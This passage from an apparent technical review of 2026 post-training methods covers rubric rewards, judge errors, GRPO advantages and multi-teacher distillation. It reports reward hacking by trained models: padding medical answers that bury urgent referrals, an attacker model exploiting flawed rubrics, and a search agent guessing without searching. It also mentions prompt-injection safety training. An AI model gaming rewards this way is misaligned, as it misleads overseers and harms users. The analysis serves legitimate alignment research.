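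The judges' natural errors were presumably a mixture of random and systematic ones, and the study did not separate them or test whether the policies exploited them. One warning sign is that answers on the legal and financial tasks grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit with every judge, which could mean fuller answers or padding. It is also odd that the largest policy improved on hard tasks with the LFM2 judge, whose scores had almost no correlation with the references'. Plesner and colleagues mention earlier work in which Qwen2.5-Math improved even with purely random rewards, which later studies attributed to a bias in the training algorithm and to leaked test questions. All the policies in this study were Qwen models, so other families may tolerate less error.

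Although none of the 12 judges was a scalar reward model, the results weaken the argument that reward models are too inaccurate to train with. Llama 2's reward models picked the annotators' choice only 63% to 65% of the time, and Qwen3 Next 80B was useful in training at a similar accuracy, though judging answers against criteria is a different task from comparing whole answers. But DeepSeek's main objection was that policies exploit reward models, which the experiment didn't test.

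### Higher rubric scores, worse medical answers

Plesner and colleagues scored their policies with the same kind of rubric that supplied the training reward. If the rubric rewards the wrong thing, that score can rise while the answers get worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports such a case.

In this study, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions for 300 steps, using GRPO with the usual weighted sum of criteria as the reward. One judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored its answers to HealthBench questions in two ways. Coverage is the score on each question's own rubric, which is the kind of score that training optimised. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising physicians had agreed on and training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

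Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, the policy wrote about four times as much. It answered the one-sentence prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Two judge models that compared the medical answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

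A weighted sum allows this because points from easy criteria can make up for failing an important one, as they did in the bicarbonate example. The researchers measured the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy that drops the main advice and mentions one more condition therefore earns a higher reward.

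The judge's errors also seem to have become more common during training. Before training, on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. After training, it did so on nearly half. Systematic error would produce this pattern, because the policy moves towards answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

To fix this, the study sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The reward is still a weighted average, but each group now counts as one item with the combined weight of its criteria.

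Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets the hard one 10% of the time and each of the two easy ones 90% of the time. Under a weighted sum, a small improvement on any of them raises the expected reward by the same amount. With grouping, if the three are independent, the group's expected reward is proportional to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9. A small improvement in the success rate on the hard criterion is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the same improvement on an easy one by only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so improving on the hard criterion raises the reward nine times as much.

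The full method, called ProRubric, also has a language model rewrite each group as one description ending in a failure clause. This clause names something that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The researchers compared it with several simpler changes, averaging over three runs each:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
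| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, unchanged wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and new weights hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only by preventing the policy from learning much. Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. In medicine, having the judge read the whole checklist and give one mark did as well as ProRubric. Gunjal and colleagues had already found this simpler method better than a weighted sum. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points and the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

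No version of the reward brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so extra material still raises the reward, and the trained model's answers grew from 3,000 characters to about 9,800. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset did better on medical advice, with an appropriateness score of 66.3, but it lowered scores on multiple-choice tests of medicine and science.

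Stopping training earlier would have reduced the damage but not prevented it. In a repeat of the medical runs, appropriateness under the weighted sum had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50, when ProRubric was still at 50.3. Across subjects, appropriateness under weighted sums fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The experiments used only 4- and 8-billion-parameter policies, and language models, not clinicians, decided whether answers met the physicians' criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also does not compare grouping with the alternatives it cites, such as dropping criteria at random during training.

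### A training score that rises and then falls

In *Autorubric*, which presents a software framework for rubric grading, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow complex instructions, rewarding it for the share of the rubric it satisfied. Its average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass over the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth.

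The reward itself declined here, unlike in the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. The policy was therefore getting worse at what it was being trained to do. Unstable training could explain this, for example if the learning rate was too high, but Rao and Callison-Burch don't establish a cause. Answers also didn't grow steadily longer.

They selected the best of ten checkpoints, from halfway through the run, which raised the score on 81 held-out prompts from 0.756 to 0.795. Because they chose the checkpoint using those same prompts, the gain is probably somewhat inflated. When a different judge model graded newly sampled answers, the gain was 0.023, which could be due to chance. Keeping an earlier checkpoint is sensible when the score falls, but the training judge's score may still be rising during reward hacking, so a developer who watches only that score can't use this remedy.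 The run was also tiny, with 402 prompts in total and 50 steps, and it updated only a small set of added parameters.

### Rubrics that reward an unsupported answer

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric is wrong. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how often language models write such rubrics. They built 169 tasks that each ask for a firm conclusion the supplied documents can't support, so an honest answer has to say so.

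One task asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials of whether it prevents infection, and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials meant no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while one explaining that the documents contain no such probability scored 36.

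For each rubric, an attacker model (Claude Opus 5) read the criteria and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible. A smaller model graded this answer and a prepared honest one. Qin and colleagues counted the rubric as exploited if the attacker's answer scored at least as high as the honest one and violated the task's list of permitted and prohibited claims. Opus 5 checked for violations in a separate step.

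Across 11 rubric writers and 150 tasks, attackers exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on the writer. Opus 5's rubrics were the most robust and GPT-5.4-mini's the least. The range rose to 36% to 98% on 45 tasks selected because at least two of three earlier rubric writers had failed on them. These higher rates show how often rubrics can be exploited on hard tasks, but not how common such tasks are. Attackers never exploited rubrics based on the list of permitted claims on those 45 tasks, so it is possible to write good rubrics for them.

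That suggests giving the rubric writer a reliable account of what the evidence supports, much as a reference answer improved the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. A general instruction is easier to provide but less effective. When Qin and colleagues told the rubric writer to reward faithful handling of the evidence, exploitation on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was larger than chance would easily explain, and even that result is weak because they made three comparisons. They also didn't check whether the new rubrics rewarded refusing questions that do have an answer.

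The rates depend heavily on which model checks for violations. When three models checked the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, Opus 5 found exploitation in 33% of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 67% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 76%. The other two also flagged all 15 cases that Opus 5 flagged, so the failures are probably real even though their frequency is uncertain.

Nobody trained a policy on these rubrics. Unlike the attacker, a policy in ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't read the rubric, so it could take longer to find the flaw. But it gets many attempts, and training makes each unsupported answer that scores well more likely.

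### How GRPO magnifies small differences in a judge's scores

Random error is easier to tolerate than systematic error, but the training algorithm can make random error worse. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in training a search agent at Amazon, one stage of an open recipe for a model with 106 billion parameters (12 billion active per token). The agent answers factual questions by searching the web. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, compares the agent's final answer with the known one and gives a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for incomplete lists. The judge doesn't always give the same answer the same score.

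Suppose k of G rollouts score higher than the rest by a gap Δ, and there are no other differences. The group's mean is then kΔ/G above the lower score, which puts each of the better rollouts Δ(G − k)/G above the mean. The sample standard deviation is

Δ · √(k(G − k) / (G(G − 1)))

GRPO divides the first quantity by the second. The gap Δ cancels, and each of the better rollouts gets

advantage = √((G − k)(G − 1) / (kG))

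For one success among 16 rollouts, this is √(15 × 15 / 16) = 3.75. It is 3.75 if the success scored 1 and the others 0, and still 3.75 if the judge gave one poor answer 0.1 and the other 15 nothing. A doubtful bit of partial credit therefore changes the policy as much as a genuine solution. A success in an evenly split group gets only 0.97, so the lone rollout has nearly four times the effect. (Dividing by 16 instead of 15 in the standard deviation would make it 3.87, and the gap would still cancel.)

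Such groups were common in this stage because Chang and colleagues kept questions that the starting policy solved in one to three of eight attempts. If the policy solves a question one time in eight, 27% of groups of 16 attempts will contain exactly one success.

Their remedy was to leave out the division, as in Dr. GRPO. A lone success with a gap of 1 then gets an advantage of 0.94, and one with a gap of 0.1 gets 0.09. In two runs that differed only in this setting, the run without the division scored higher at every matched check on held-out questions, ranging from 55.8 to 64.8, while the other ranged from 49.7 to 58.7. With the division, the randomness of the policy's token choices also rose faster, without a corresponding gain on those questions.

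This is the only experiment here on a policy of that size, but it consists of one pair of runs on one task with about 2,200 questions. Plesner and colleagues kept the division and still got good results from cheap judges, so it doesn't always ruin training. It probably matters most when a judge gives partial credit and few rollouts succeed. Leaving out the division also doesn't correct for a judge that consistently scores wrong answers above correct ones, because the wrong answers still get a positive advantage.

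Chang and colleagues had to change what they rewarded to deal with those errors. At first the search agent earned a small bonus for putting a final answer in a box, and it learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching. They removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. In an earlier stage that trained instruction following, they had attached about ten criteria to each prompt, including some for optional content. The policy wrote long, repetitive answers to cover as many criteria as it could. Limiting the criteria to what an answer must contain made the answers shorter.

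They also ordered the whole recipe by how easily a policy could game each reward, leaving the most vulnerable until late so that the policy would spend less time training against it. The search reward still doesn't stop the agent from making two irrelevant searches and then giving an answer it had memorised, so Chang and colleagues inspect the agent's attempts for this behaviour.

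## 2026: Specialist models merged by on-policy distillation

Chang and colleagues trained one model in a series of reinforcement learning stages, which they had to order carefully. In 2026, several developers instead trained a separate specialist for each field, using whatever reward suited that field, and then merged the specialists into one model. The merge rewards the student model for matching the specialists, so this stage can run without a reward model, a judge or a checker. The student can still learn preferences from a specialist that was trained on them.

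### Why one run became hard to manage

A single reinforcement learning run over mathematics, code, tool use and chat mixes prompts of every kind in each batch. NVIDIA started with a mixed run for Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from June 2026. Each batch held 8,192 rollouts, 16 for each of 512 prompts, across about 15 kinds of task. If the prompts were split equally, each kind would get about 34 per update. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA reports that adding tasks diluted the training signal for each one and made the tasks harder to balance.

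Improving one skill can also make another worse, which Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, describes as a see-saw in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Training the skills one after another doesn't avoid this. In *MOPD* (2026), Ma, Wei and colleagues trained a model on instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering, and its mathematics accuracy fell during the last stage.

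Training each specialist in a separate run also means that if one field needs different settings, the developer has to restart only that specialist, not a combined run covering every field. Lambert and Timbers, in their review for Interconnects, add that a large company can give each specialist to a different team.

### How a teacher scores each token

Xiaomi introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) with MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026. The basic method has five steps:

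1. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples from every field.
2. It trains a copy for each field with reinforcement learning and that field's own reward. These copies become the teachers, and their parameters no longer change.
3. The student, which starts from the fine-tuned model in step 1, samples a rollout for a prompt.
4. The prompt's field determines which teacher reads the rollout. The teacher writes nothing itself. It computes the probability that it would have given each of the student's tokens, after the same preceding text.
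5. The update gives each token its own advantage and makes it more or less likely accordingly.

The advantage is

advantage of token t = log π_T(token t) − log π(token t)

where π_T is the teacher and π is the student. Suppose the student samples a token to which it gave a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives 0.6. The advantage is log(0.6 / 0.2) = +1.10, so the token becomes more likely. If it samples a token to which it gave 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.05, the advantage is −2.30 and the token becomes less likely. A token on which they agree gets 0.

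Unlike GRPO, on-policy distillation doesn't need a group of rollouts to compare. Ma and colleagues and NVIDIA both sampled one rollout per prompt, and NVIDIA found no benefit from sampling more.

To see what the student is optimising, suppose these two tokens are alternatives at the same position, and a third takes the remaining probability, 0.3 under the student and 0.35 under the teacher. Its advantage is +0.15. Weighted by how often the student samples each token, the average advantage is

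0.2 × 1.10 + 0.5 × (−2.30) + 0.3 × 0.15 = −0.89

The average advantage at each position equals minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so raising it brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Researchers call this direction reverse KL because it averages over the student's tokens, whereas traditional distillation averages over the teacher's. A line of reasoning that the student never samples therefore gets no score, even if the teacher gives it a high probability.

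A small share of tokens accounts for most of the learning. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of the gradient on the student's next-token scores is proportional to the size of the advantage times one minus the student's probability for the token. For the two tokens above, that gives 0.88 and 1.15. At the end of one of the paper's mathematics runs, the 5% of tokens with the largest gaps accounted for 54% of the total gradient size.

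A very large gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities for a token could dominate an update. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the advantage is −13.1. Ma and colleagues clip advantages to between −5 and +5. Shao and colleagues report that Moonshot AI also clips them for its model Kimi K3.

Developers disagree about whether to score only the sampled token. DeepSeek found that this gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. For DeepSeek-V4, it instead compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens at every position. NVIDIA tried matching the full distribution, or only its most likely tokens, and got worse results on some tool-using tasks. Ma and colleagues found that matching the teacher's top 64 tokens did slightly worse than scoring the sampled one. DeepSeek's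 description includes no comparison between its method and sampled-token scoring, and the other results come from different models, so the better choice may depend on the setup.

### Merging compared with training together

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with other ways of combining skills, starting each time from the same fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They measured how much of each specialist's improvement over that starting model the combined model achieved, with 100% meaning that it matched the specialist.

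| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOPD | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all fields together | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one field after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |

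MOPD had the highest average score, but its lead over training on all fields together is uncertain. Most of that lead comes from software engineering, where MOPD solved eight more tasks out of 500 (1.6 points) in a single evaluation. The results show that merging can match joint training and perhaps beat it.

The merged model also plateaued after only about 25,000 rollouts in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while joint training used 150,000 to 180,000 per field to approach the same performance. But each specialist had already used 150,000 to 175,000 rollouts, so the whole procedure did not use fewer rollouts than joint training.

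### MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4

For MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, Xiaomi trained specialist teachers in search, coding, general tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. A teacher can also be a model that has had only supervised fine-tuning or, where no specialist is better than the student, a frozen copy of the student.

After the merge, the student roughly matched its teachers on AIME 2025 (94.1% against 93.9%) and SWE-bench Verified (73.4% against 74.2%). It fell short on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, where it rose only from 42.5 to 45.4 while its teacher scored 51.7. For writing and chat, Xiaomi lists the student itself as the best teacher, so the scores should have stayed much the same, but creative writing on Arena-Hard fell from 90.1 to 86.2 and the score on its hard prompts rose from 50.0 to 54.1.

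Xiaomi doesn't rely on teachers alone. By default it adds an outcome reward:

advantage of token t = log π_T(token t) − log π(token t) + α · A

Here A is the rollout's advantage, computed from the score of a checker or other outcome grader (with GRPO, for example), and α is its weight. With α = 0.5 and an outcome advantage of −1, the token that the teacher scored at +1.10 now gets +0.60. The teacher's score for a token can therefore still outweigh the grade for the whole answer. Ma and colleagues left out the outcome reward in their comparison.

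DeepSeek had already trained specialists for DeepSeek-V3.2 in late 2025. According to Interconnects, it trained six, then fine-tuned one model on their outputs before a final GRPO run that mixed all fields. For DeepSeek-V4, it replaced that run entirely with distillation from more than ten teachers, weighted by importance. Some of the specialists reason for longer than others because DeepSeek trained them with different length penalties and context limits.

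Adding more teachers takes little extra compute because only one needs to process each rollout. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merge of twelve specialists in which each prompt goes to one teacher and the KL divergence is the whole objective. In stages like this, teacher probabilities are the primary target by every measure. The specialists' own training still depends on checkers and judges, so whether teacher probabilities are the primary target of the whole recipe depends on how much training took place before the merge.

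### How much of the teachers' gains Nemotron recovers

NVIDIA merged its teachers twice. After the first merge, it trained further teachers from the merged student, then distilled from these and the earlier teachers together. The last column is the share of the gap between the starting student and the teacher that the two merges closed.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | First merge | Second merge | Teacher | Recovered |
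| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| Multi-Challenge | Long conversations | 60.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 117% |
| TauBench Telecom | Customer service with tools | 82.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software bugs | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| GDPval | Office work | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
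| OmniScience | Avoiding made-up answers | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
| IFBench | Exact instructions | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 72% |
| BrowseComp | Web search | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| IMOAnswerBench | Olympiad mathematics | 84.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| HLE | Difficult academic questions | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

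The percentages exaggerate some differences. On Multi-Challenge, 117% means the student scored half a point above its teacher. The gap was larger on Terminal Bench, where the student beat its teacher by four points. NVIDIA suggests that training on office work helped with command-line tasks involving data.

The student recovered much less of the teacher's advantage on academic and contest questions. Much of the advantage of NVIDIA's reasoning teacher came from further fine-tuning, largely on solutions written by DeepSeek-V4 models. The student had not been trained on these solutions and rarely produced similar reasoning, so the teacher had few chances to reward it. Distillation worked better where the student already produced useful steps and needed to choose among them more reliably.

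### Teachers from a different pipeline

NVIDIA's teams developed many of the teachers in parallel with the student, often using different fine-tuning data, and found that such teachers merged badly. A teacher's probabilities are a less reliable guide when the student writes text unlike the teacher's own. NVIDIA therefore added a short warm-up that lightly fine-tuned the student on examples from the teacher's training data. The merge raised the GDPval score from 28.9 to 46.7 with the warm-up, but only to 35.3 without it. The BrowseComp score was 44.4 with the warm-up and 33.0 without it, while the HLE score hardly changed.

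Some of that improvement may come from ordinary imitation during the warm-up. How much is unclear, because NVIDIA gives no scores for the student between the warm-up and distillation. The recovery rates for office work and web search include the warm-up's effect, so they overstate what distillation does by itself.

Ma and colleagues saw a worse failure when they replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a larger and stronger model. The student's AIME 2025 score after merging fell from 51.5% to 45.6%. When they matched the top 64 tokens instead of scoring the sampled one, it fell to 0.9%. The initial divergence per token was about five times as large as with the specialist. An outside teacher doesn't always cause this, since Shao and colleagues successfully trained smaller Qwen3 models with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Still, a teacher's own score is a poor predictor of how well a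 student will learn from it.

### Where preferences enter

One of NVIDIA's teachers specialises in chat. NVIDIA trained it with several rounds of what it calls RLHF, using a generative reward model that compares two answers in a conversation. NVIDIA had noticed that stronger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when that model was smaller, and that written reasoning reduced this but did not stop it. It therefore built a larger reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra.

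The judge can follow written principles supplied with the conversation. After each round, NVIDIA looked for weaknesses in the policy's chat answers and collected data to address them. It could also adjust the principles. NVIDIA trained the teacher for instruction following and factual accuracy on some preference-rewarded prompts as well, to keep the teacher's answers helpful while it learned from narrower rewards.

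Other developers use different rewards for the equivalent teachers:

| Model | Teacher or task | What rewarded it | Rewards added during the merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Helpfulness and safety | Judge model with rubrics and reference answers | Outcome rewards, by default |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Tasks that are hard to verify | The policy acting as judge, with rubrics | None |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Chat | Generative reward model comparing answers | None |
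| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Safety when using tools | Program | None |

The last of these needs no preferences. NVIDIA hides a malicious instruction in a document the agent has to read, and a program checks whether the agent makes the tool call the attacker wanted. So you can't tell what kind of reward a teacher was trained with just because its name includes "safety" or "alignment".

The American company Reflection AI announced Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, on 5 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that Reflection trained the main model on more than 100 million rollouts and trained a separate safety and alignment model from the same starting checkpoint. Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) adds that the alignment model had its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that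 Reflection merged the two models with MOPD. Neither article says whether people, a reward model, a judge or a program graded the alignment model. Reflection planned to publish a technical report later in October.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives the alignment teacher 30% of a merge, more than any of the three vision and video teachers. It describes no checker in that stage.

Removing the reward model from the final stage doesn't remove its influence. Suppose a chat teacher has become the best possible policy for a reward r under the RLHF objective, so that π_T ∝ π₀ · exp(r / β). Substituting this into the average of log π_T − log π gives

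E[r] / β − KL(π ‖ π₀) − a constant

Apart from the constant and the division by β, this is the RLHF objective again. A student that matched such a teacher would maximise the old reward without running the reward model. Real teachers stop short of the optimum, and many train without the penalty, so the equivalence is only approximate. But if the teacher learned to exploit a flaw in the reward, the student can learn to exploit it too. The merge does limit how far the student takes this, since its average reward is highest when it matches the teacher.

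### What the student may not inherit

A student model can match its teacher on the training tasks without matching it on other tasks. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first tested this with a small model trained on artificial arithmetic problems. A teacher was trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and a student learned from it on the same problems. The student improved 93% to 96% as much as the teacher on those problems, but only 76% to 86% as much on problems with 15 to 17 operations.

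They then trained Qwen3-8B on three mathematics datasets. On the easier tests, students reached 97% of their specialist teachers' scores. On harder competitions, distillation reduced forgetting but did not prevent it. Students scored 8.6 points below the model they had started from, while their teachers had lost 11.4 points. With several teachers, students' scores fell by an average of 11.2 points, compared with 15.7 for reinforcement learning on the mixed datasets.

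This result follows partly from how Wang and colleagues grouped the tests. They counted a test as familiar only if all three teachers kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it, so at least one teacher had declined on each of the remaining tests. A further experiment avoids this problem by using Qwen3-32B as the teacher. It was generally stronger than the student on the hard tests as well, but the student still lost 3.0 points on them.

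Combining skills was also difficult. After learning coding from one teacher and handling long documents from another, the student improved on tests of each skill but did no better than the original model at coding tasks with long inputs.

Broader training data and a stronger teacher together eliminated the forgetting in these experiments. Developers of released models already use far more varied prompts than Wang and colleagues did, so their models may forget less. Nobody in these studies measured whether a chat or safety teacher's behaviour carries over to unfamiliar requests, which is the most important question for preferences. NVIDIA used single-turn rollouts for most tool-using tasks in its merge because complete attempts took too long to mix efficiently with other tasks. It has not established whether longer rollouts would help.

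### Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers

Microsoft merged its specialists differently for MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026. According to Interconnects, Microsoft trained three specialists with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned one model on their written solutions, and finished with another reinforcement learning run. Lambert and Timbers consider this method closer to DeepSeek-R1's than to DeepSeek-V4's.

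Traces can expose the student to reasoning it would never sample by itself, which is where NVIDIA's merge recovered least. They also don't require the teacher to score unfamiliar text. But like other supervised fine-tuning, training on traces doesn't correct the student's own mistakes. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, it matched the specialist in instruction following but recovered only 65% of the specialist's gain in software engineering. Shao and colleagues found a larger difference with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, whose accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 56% after training on the teacher's solutions but rose to 67% with on-policy distillation.

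Microsoft followed the fine-tuning with more reinforcement learning. Neither comparison included that step, so they don't show that Microsoft's complete recipe is worse. NVIDIA suggests combining the two approaches by fine-tuning the student on the teachers' outputs before distillation, but it did not test this systematically. Microsoft's order has a clear disadvantage, because the final reinforcement learning run needs its own reward and the developer again has to decide how to score every kind of task it includes.

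## 2025–2026: Open models that keep a separate preference stage

Some open recipes train a single model with a separate preference stage, instead of training chat behaviour in one specialist model and merging it with others trained for everything else. Amazon's Rufus-Air (September 2026) and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super both end their reinforcement learning with RLHF, while Olmo 3 goes through DPO before its reinforcement learning starts. These recipes are the best evidence that checkers and judges did not simply replace preferences, although the three preference stages differ greatly.

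### Rufus-Air's eight stages

Rufus-Air starts from the base model of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. Chang and colleagues trained it in eight stages, each continuing from the checkpoint that the last one produced. The scores are from before and after each stage, on one of the benchmarks it targeted:

| Stage | What supplies the reward | Benchmark | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | None (example answers) | | | |
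| Reasoning | Checkers | GPQA | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Tests | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Programs and a judge model | Multi-Challenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General tool use | Program that inspects the final state | TauBench Retail | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding agent | Tests run in a sandbox | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | Judge model with the known answer | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
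| RLHF | Reward model | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

The stages are ordered by how easily a policy can game each reward. Instruction following comes before two stages that programs score, even though a judge model scores it. Chang and colleagues explain that following instructions is close to what the policy already does, so the policy has little room to exploit the judge. They saw no serious hacking in this stage, but only after they dropped the optional criteria that made answers long and repetitive.

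They put RLHF last because they consider its reward the most exposed to exploitation, and they argue that this shortens the time the policy spends training against it. That argument seems incomplete. Each reward in a pipeline like this one applies only during its own stage, so RLHF runs for the same 30 steps wherever it is placed. But if RLHF came early, six later stages could reinforce any bad behavior it introduced or overwrite its improvements, because every stage updates the same parameters. If it comes last, both its improvements and any damage remain in the finished model.

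Chang and colleagues tested one part of the training order and found that instruction-following training produced larger gains when it started from the reasoning checkpoint than directly from the fine-tuned model. They report that the full order worked, but they did not compare it with other orders or with merging specialist models.

### An 8-billion-parameter reward model

The team added RLHF for two reasons. The policy's final answers had grown longer over the earlier stages, apart from a dip during instruction-following training, without becoming correspondingly more useful. Those stages also included no explicit check of the final answer for harmful or incoherent content.

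The reward comes from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an openly available scalar reward model, so Amazon collected no new human labels. It is much smaller than the 106-billion-parameter policy, as was the reward model for the largest InstructGPT relative to its policy. The team chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own answers rather than a fixed set of pairs, but didn't compare the two methods.

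To discourage long answers, the team subtracts a penalty from the positive scores of over-length answers. The penalty grows linearly with length. For example, a long answer that scores +4 might drop to +3, while one that scores −4 stays at −4. Chang and colleagues don't explain why negative scores are exempt. If the penalty works as a multiplier, one reason could be that shrinking a negative score would move it towards zero and so reward length.

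The exception is awkward for this kind of reward model, because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. Overlong answers receive a penalty when all the policy's answers to a prompt happen to score above zero, but not when they all score below zero, even if the answers differ in quality by just as much.

### What the reward model could not judge

The team considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts. It first removed examples with empty or otherwise broken answers, then had the reward model score the existing answers in each dataset.

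| Prompt set | Usable pairs | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

HelpSteer3 did badly in training, even though it had the largest average gap between the reward model's scores for good and bad answers. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, and Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model could not score these more varied and complex tasks reliably. Ivison and colleagues and Weng and colleagues had found the same mismatch between ranking and training. The average gap also doesn't show how consistent the scores are, and it is measured on answers that other models wrote, not the policy's own.

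Prompts from the instruction-following and agent stages were also unsuitable, because the reward model's scores didn't reliably reflect whether an answer met a complicated set of constraints. Weng and colleagues had seen the same weakness in another Skywork reward model.

Training on all the prompts in HH-RLHF, a 2022 set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, also failed at first and noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. The team then filtered out the broken examples, about a third of the dataset, and used the remaining 75,815 prompts for the final run. HH-RLHF's answers average fewer than 80 tokens, which made it the easiest of the three sets for the reward model to score. The team doesn't report a trial with the Arena prompts, whose answers are by far the longest.

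These trials make the preference stage look more fragile than the final scores suggest. With the same reward model and policy, one set of prompts helped and another hurt, and the dataset statistics did not predict which would help.

### What the stage gained, and what it cost

Arena-Hard v2 compares a model's answers with those of an early GPT-4, using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Rufus-Air's win rate rose from 83.06% to 89.05% on hard prompts and from 38.56% to 52.97% on creative writing.

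On hard prompts, Rufus-Air was already far ahead of Z.ai's own GLM-4.5-Air (55.0%) before the preference stage, so fine-tuning and the earlier rewards must account for most of that lead. On creative writing, the preference stage made a large difference, but Rufus-Air still finished behind GLM-4.5-Air (60.3%), which Z.ai had trained from the same base model with several kinds of grader. Chang and colleagues note that they haven't tried a reward model tuned for style.

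Side effects were small on the three benchmarks monitored during the run. IFBench rose from 80.0 to 80.7, AIME 2024 fell from 85.0 to 83.75, and AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so its drop, the largest change of the three, equals less than half a problem.

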